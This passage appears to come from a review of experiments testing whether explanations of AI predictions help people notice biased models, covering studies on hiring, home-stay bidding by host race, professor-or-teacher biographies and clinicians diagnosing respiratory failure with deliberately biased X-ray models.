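This result is based on very few decisions. The comparison used only pairs with equal total scores, and 130 participants saw such pairs both before and after using the assistant. The difference between two candidates' totals had a standard deviation of about 5 points, so if the differences followed a bell curve, about 8% of pairs were tied, or roughly one of the 14 mixed pairs in each set. That would give about 139 participants with a tied pair in both sets, close to the actual 130. Each person's "shift" therefore probably compares one or two choices made before using the assistant with one or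 two made after. Kuhl and Bush also don't report whether either group's shift differed significantly from zero, so their data are better evidence that explanations changed the after-effect than that explanations reversed it.

It is less surprising that people followed the assistant without noticing its bias. They judged one pair at a time, and the favoured candidate always had at least one higher score, so each recommendation looked defensible. Even someone who counted their own choices might have seen nothing odd. Following the assistant in 70% of the 14 close pairs means choosing the favoured sex about ten times, and a person tossing a coin would choose that sex ten or more times in about 9% of attempts. The assistant favoured the same sex in all 14 pairs, which would happen by chance only about once in 8,000 attempts, but participants never saw a running count, and six same-sex pairs interrupted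 the pattern.

Deference to the assistant can't explain a shift that continues after the assistant is gone. People may have come to associate the favoured sex with the right answer, or tried to stay consistent with their earlier choices. Kuhl and Bush suggest *reactance*, or resistance to being steered, as an explanation for the shift in the opposite direction. Someone might resist the assistant's advice and find its reasons unconvincing without working out what was wrong with them. The experiment did not test any of these mechanisms.

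### Lower bids for Black hosts

Explanations that showed the protected attribute made decisions less fair in *The Effects of AI Biases and Explanations on Human Decision Fairness* (Wang, Liang and Yin, 2023). Participants acted as travel agents who bid for one-night stays in New York homes. They earned half of what was left of the client's budget if their bid met the host's hidden asking price, and nothing if it fell short. The best bid was therefore the lowest one that met the asking price.

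An AI model predicted that price from a profile of the listing, which included the host's race. A high-bias version predicted a considerably lower price when the host was Black, and in a low-bias version race hardly affected the prediction. Half of the groups with a model also saw SHAP values, with features that raised the predicted price in red and those that lowered it in blue. A fifth group had no model. After attention checks, 459 people remained.

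The researchers measured fairness as the average bid to Black hosts minus the average bid to White hosts, with each bid taken as a share of the client's budget. Participants bid on ten listings, including two that closely matched except for the host's race. The table gives median differences.

| | All ten listings | Matched pair |
|---|---|---|
| Low-bias model | −0.004 | −0.008 |
| High-bias model | −0.082 | −0.032 |
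| Without explanations | −0.011 | 0 |
| With explanations | −0.023 | −0.036 |

Both the model's bias (p < 0.001) and the explanations (p = 0.025 for all ten listings and 0.032 for the pair of nearly identical homes) made bids significantly less fair. With a $200 budget, the median person who saw explanations bid about $7 less for the Black host's home than for the other home in the pair. The tests of explanations combine the two models, and the researchers don't report whether explanations did more harm with the high-bias model.

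To see how the bias reached people's bids, Wang, Liang and Yin calculated the model's influence on each bid:

$$I = \frac{b-c}{a-c}.$$

Here $b$ is the participant's bid, $a$ is the model's prediction, and $c$ is the average bid on the same listing by people without the model. If people without the model bid $150 on average, the model predicts $110, and a participant bids $130, the influence is 0.5. When the high-bias model's prediction was below $c$, it lowered bids more for Black hosts than for White hosts. Explanations seemed to widen this difference, but the evidence is borderline (p = 0.061).

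The researchers suggest that explanations made the bias look like a hidden pattern in the data. The pattern was real in this market, where Black hosts charged an average of $134.60 for comparable listings and White hosts charged $161.80. Bidders could infer from a blue cell for race that a Black host would probably accept less, and the bonus rewarded them for acting on it. Some may have noticed that the model used race and exploited it, but the researchers did not ask.

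When participants then bid on ten more listings without the model, the groups no longer differed significantly. The researchers note that ten listings without feedback may be too few for people to learn a bias. This result is also a reason to be cautious about the lasting shift in the hiring experiment, which was based on much less evidence.

### Gendered words in biographies

Both experiments discussed so far combined biased and less biased recommendations, or true and false reasons, in ways that complicate the result. *On Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kuehl, 2023) kept the recommendations identical and changed only the explanation. The study used text rather than images or tables, but the highlighted words work like other feature attributions.

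In one study, 600 lay people read 14 short biographies and decided whether each person was a professor or a teacher. Everyone received the same recommendations, eight right and six wrong. The wrong ones followed gender stereotypes, labelling three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

One group saw no explanation. The other two saw LIME highlights from two different models that gave the same answers. One model used job-related words such as "faculty" or "kindergarten", and the other used words that predict gender, such as pronouns, "husband" and "wife".

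People who saw highlighted gendered words overrode more recommendations. People who saw highlighted job-related words overrode the fewest, and corrected fewer wrong ones than people without explanations. Neither kind of highlighting improved accuracy, which was 59.5% without explanations, 56.9% with job-related words and 58.0% with gendered words. Someone who followed every recommendation would have been right 57.1% of the time.

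Highlighting gendered words made the errors more equal between women and men. Without explanations, participants mistook 41.3% of the women professors for teachers, but only 21.9% of the men professors. Gendered highlights cut this gap from about 19 percentage points to 9.7, while job-related highlights widened it. Participants who saw gendered highlights were more likely to reject the label "teacher" for a woman, whether or not she was a teacher.

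That readiness cost little accuracy because the model was wrong so often. If a model is right in a share $a$ of cases, and people override a share $c$ of its wrong answers and $d$ of its right ones, then

$$\text{accuracy} = a(1-d) + (1-a)\,c.$$

If an explanation raises both $c$ and $d$ by 10 percentage points, accuracy changes by $10(1-2a)$ points. When the model gets eight out of 14 answers right, accuracy falls by 1.4 points. If the model were right 90% of the time, it would fall by 8 points. A bank or hospital would normally use a model closer to 90%, so the fairer distribution of errors would come with a substantial loss of accuracy.

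Participants rated the fairness of the model's procedures at 2.54 out of 5 when the explanations showed gendered words and 3.53 when they showed job-related ones, although the recommendations, including the stereotyped errors, were identical. They were applying fairness through unawareness, which treats a model as fair if it doesn't use gender, so the job-related words reassured them about a model that deserved no more confidence than the other.

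### Clinicians and biased X-ray models

The reviewers in these experiments were lay people, and experts might do better. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. They judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD).

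They assessed two patients alone and six with a model's predictions. For three of the six, the model was biased. The trial registration, University of Michigan's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, describes three versions, of which each clinician saw one:

- a model that always predicted heart failure in patients with a body mass index of 30 or more;
- a model that always predicted pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over;
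- a model that always predicted COPD when the X-ray had gone through a particular image filter.

A random half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps on the X-rays. For the biased models, the heatmaps marked irrelevant areas. One of the researchers told Axios that the heart failure heatmap highlighted body fat (*AI guardrails can fall short in health care*, 2023). The pneumonia heatmap marked signs of low bone density, according to an article from the researchers' university (Malcom and Smith, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*).

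| Predictions | Change in accuracy without heatmaps | Change with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are relative to an accuracy of 73.0% without a model. When predictions were biased, adding heatmaps raised accuracy by only about 2.3 points (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), which was not significant. Jabbour and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps did not mitigate the harm. This is the best reading of the data, though a benefit at the top of the interval would restore almost two-thirds of the accuracy lost to biased predictions.

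Jabbour told The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, that the team had deliberately made the explanations obvious and expected clinicians to see that the model was misbehaving. The study measured diagnoses, so it can't show how many noticed. A clinician might have thought it reasonable for the model to consider body fat, since obesity raises the risk of heart failure. Many also had no particular reason to be suspicious, since two-thirds did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics, according to AuntMinnie's radiology news report *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

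Distrusting the prediction would not have been enough either, because the clinician still had to make a difficult diagnosis. A later experiment by an overlapping team suggests that people don't simply return to their own judgement when a bad prediction is withheld. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) had 259 clinicians choose treatments for similar patients, without explanations. On the difficult conditions for which the model was mostly wrong, clinicians chose correctly 62% of the time alone and 50% of the time when they saw its predictions. Another group didn't see these predictions and was told that the system was deferring to them. Their accuracy partly recovered, but they left more conditions untreated than they did without the model. Perhaps they took the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was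 wrong, although they had confirmed beforehand that it didn't mean this.

### Other clinical studies

Studies of models without a planted bias give mixed results. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a 2025 review, includes 13 studies that measured whether explanations improved clinicians' performance with AI. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found that explanations worsened performance.

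*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) reports an experiment typical of those that found no effect from explanations. The accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons on brain scans rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with a model's predictions, and only to 88.5% when SmoothGrad heatmaps were added. But *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024) found that 76 dermatologists were significantly more accurate with explanations than with predictions alone (p = 0.013). Such a gain doesn't show that explanations would help people detect a systematic bias. If a model is usually right, people can become more accurate just by following it more often.

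A study of skin diagnosis, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, distinguished between these possibilities by looking at the model's right and wrong answers separately. Its nearly 800 participants ranged from lay people to primary care physicians, and some of the explanations came from a language model. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, reports that the written explanations raised lay people's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right but misled them when it was wrong. The effect was much weaker, but still present, among clinicians.

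Lay people improved overall because they deferred to a good model, one of the researchers explains in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT article. Written explanations also made them more confident in their wrong answers. The same study used a model trained to perform equally well across skin tones, which reduced the differences in people's diagnoses. As in the bidding experiment, a fairer model led to fairer decisions without anyone having to notice a fault.

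### Stated trust and reliance

Clinical evidence gives little support for using trust ratings to judge whether an explanation has made people more cautious. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites earlier research in which clinicians said they were sceptical of AI advice but relied on it anyway.

In *Care to Explain?*, Prinster, Mahmood and Saria (2024) had 220 physicians assess chest X-rays with simulated AI advice. Some saw explanations of the particular image, and others saw explanations based on typical examples. Physicians accepted or rejected the advice faster with explanations of the particular image, whether the advice was right or wrong. The researchers call this speed "simple trust". The type of explanation had no clear effect on physicians' ratings of the AI's usefulness or of their own confidence, so a questionnaire alone would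 have missed the difference.

In the hiring experiment, too, trust ratings did not differ significantly, although later choices did. But participants gave these ratings at the end, and the ratings covered qualities such as the assistant's speed and reliability. A participant could consider the assistant fast and mostly reliable and still resist its bias toward men.

Attitudes and behaviour sometimes change together. In Schoeffer and colleagues' study of biographies, people who gave the lowest fairness ratings overrode 52% of recommendations, and people who gave the highest overrode 31%. Trust and agreement with wrong predictions also rose together in the bar exam study by Correll and colleagues. But in the biographies study, people who gave low ratings overrode more of both the right and the wrong recommendations, so the ratings indicated how often people would override the model but not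 how well they would choose when to do so. The study also collected the ratings after the task, so some participants may have rated the model as unfair because they had just repeatedly disagreed with it.

### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in what the explanation showed and in what a reviewer stood to gain by ignoring it.

| Task | What the explanation showed | A reason to follow the model anyway | Decisions with the explanation |
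|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | A lower score, never the candidate's sex | The chosen candidate had some advantage | No clear change while the assistant was present |
| Bidding | The host's race, among 21 features | Using race could earn a larger bonus | Less fair |
| Biographies, gendered words | "She", "husband" | Little, since these words don't describe a job | More overrides, more equal errors |
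| Biographies, job-related words | "Faculty", "kindergarten" | The words seem sensible | Fewer overrides, less equal errors |
| Respiratory failure | Irrelevant parts of an X-ray | The diagnosis is hard to make alone | No clear change |

Showing the protected attribute is evidently not enough, since race was visible in the bidding task and gender in the loan study. In both, the attribute helped predict the outcome participants were asked about. Reviewers who want to be accurate have a reason to use such a feature, and paying them for accuracy strengthens that reason. The biographies study also paid for accuracy, at five pence per correct answer, but few people would think the word "she" shows that someone is a teacher when the rest of the text describes her work.

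The biographies also made it easy to act on an objection. There were only two answers, so anyone who rejected "teacher" could choose "professor", and the stereotype suggested which way to correct. The X-ray heatmaps didn't show clinicians how to correct a prediction. If a heatmap highlights body fat, a clinician may doubt a prediction of heart failure, but the patient may still have it.

This account fits the results, but it was proposed after they were known, and the experiments also differ in their participants, stakes and measures. A good test would be to repeat the bidding task with the same listings, model and coloured cells, but pay half of the bidders a fixed fee instead of a bonus. If explanations still widened the gap between bids to Black and White hosts among those bidders, the bonus would not be the reason.
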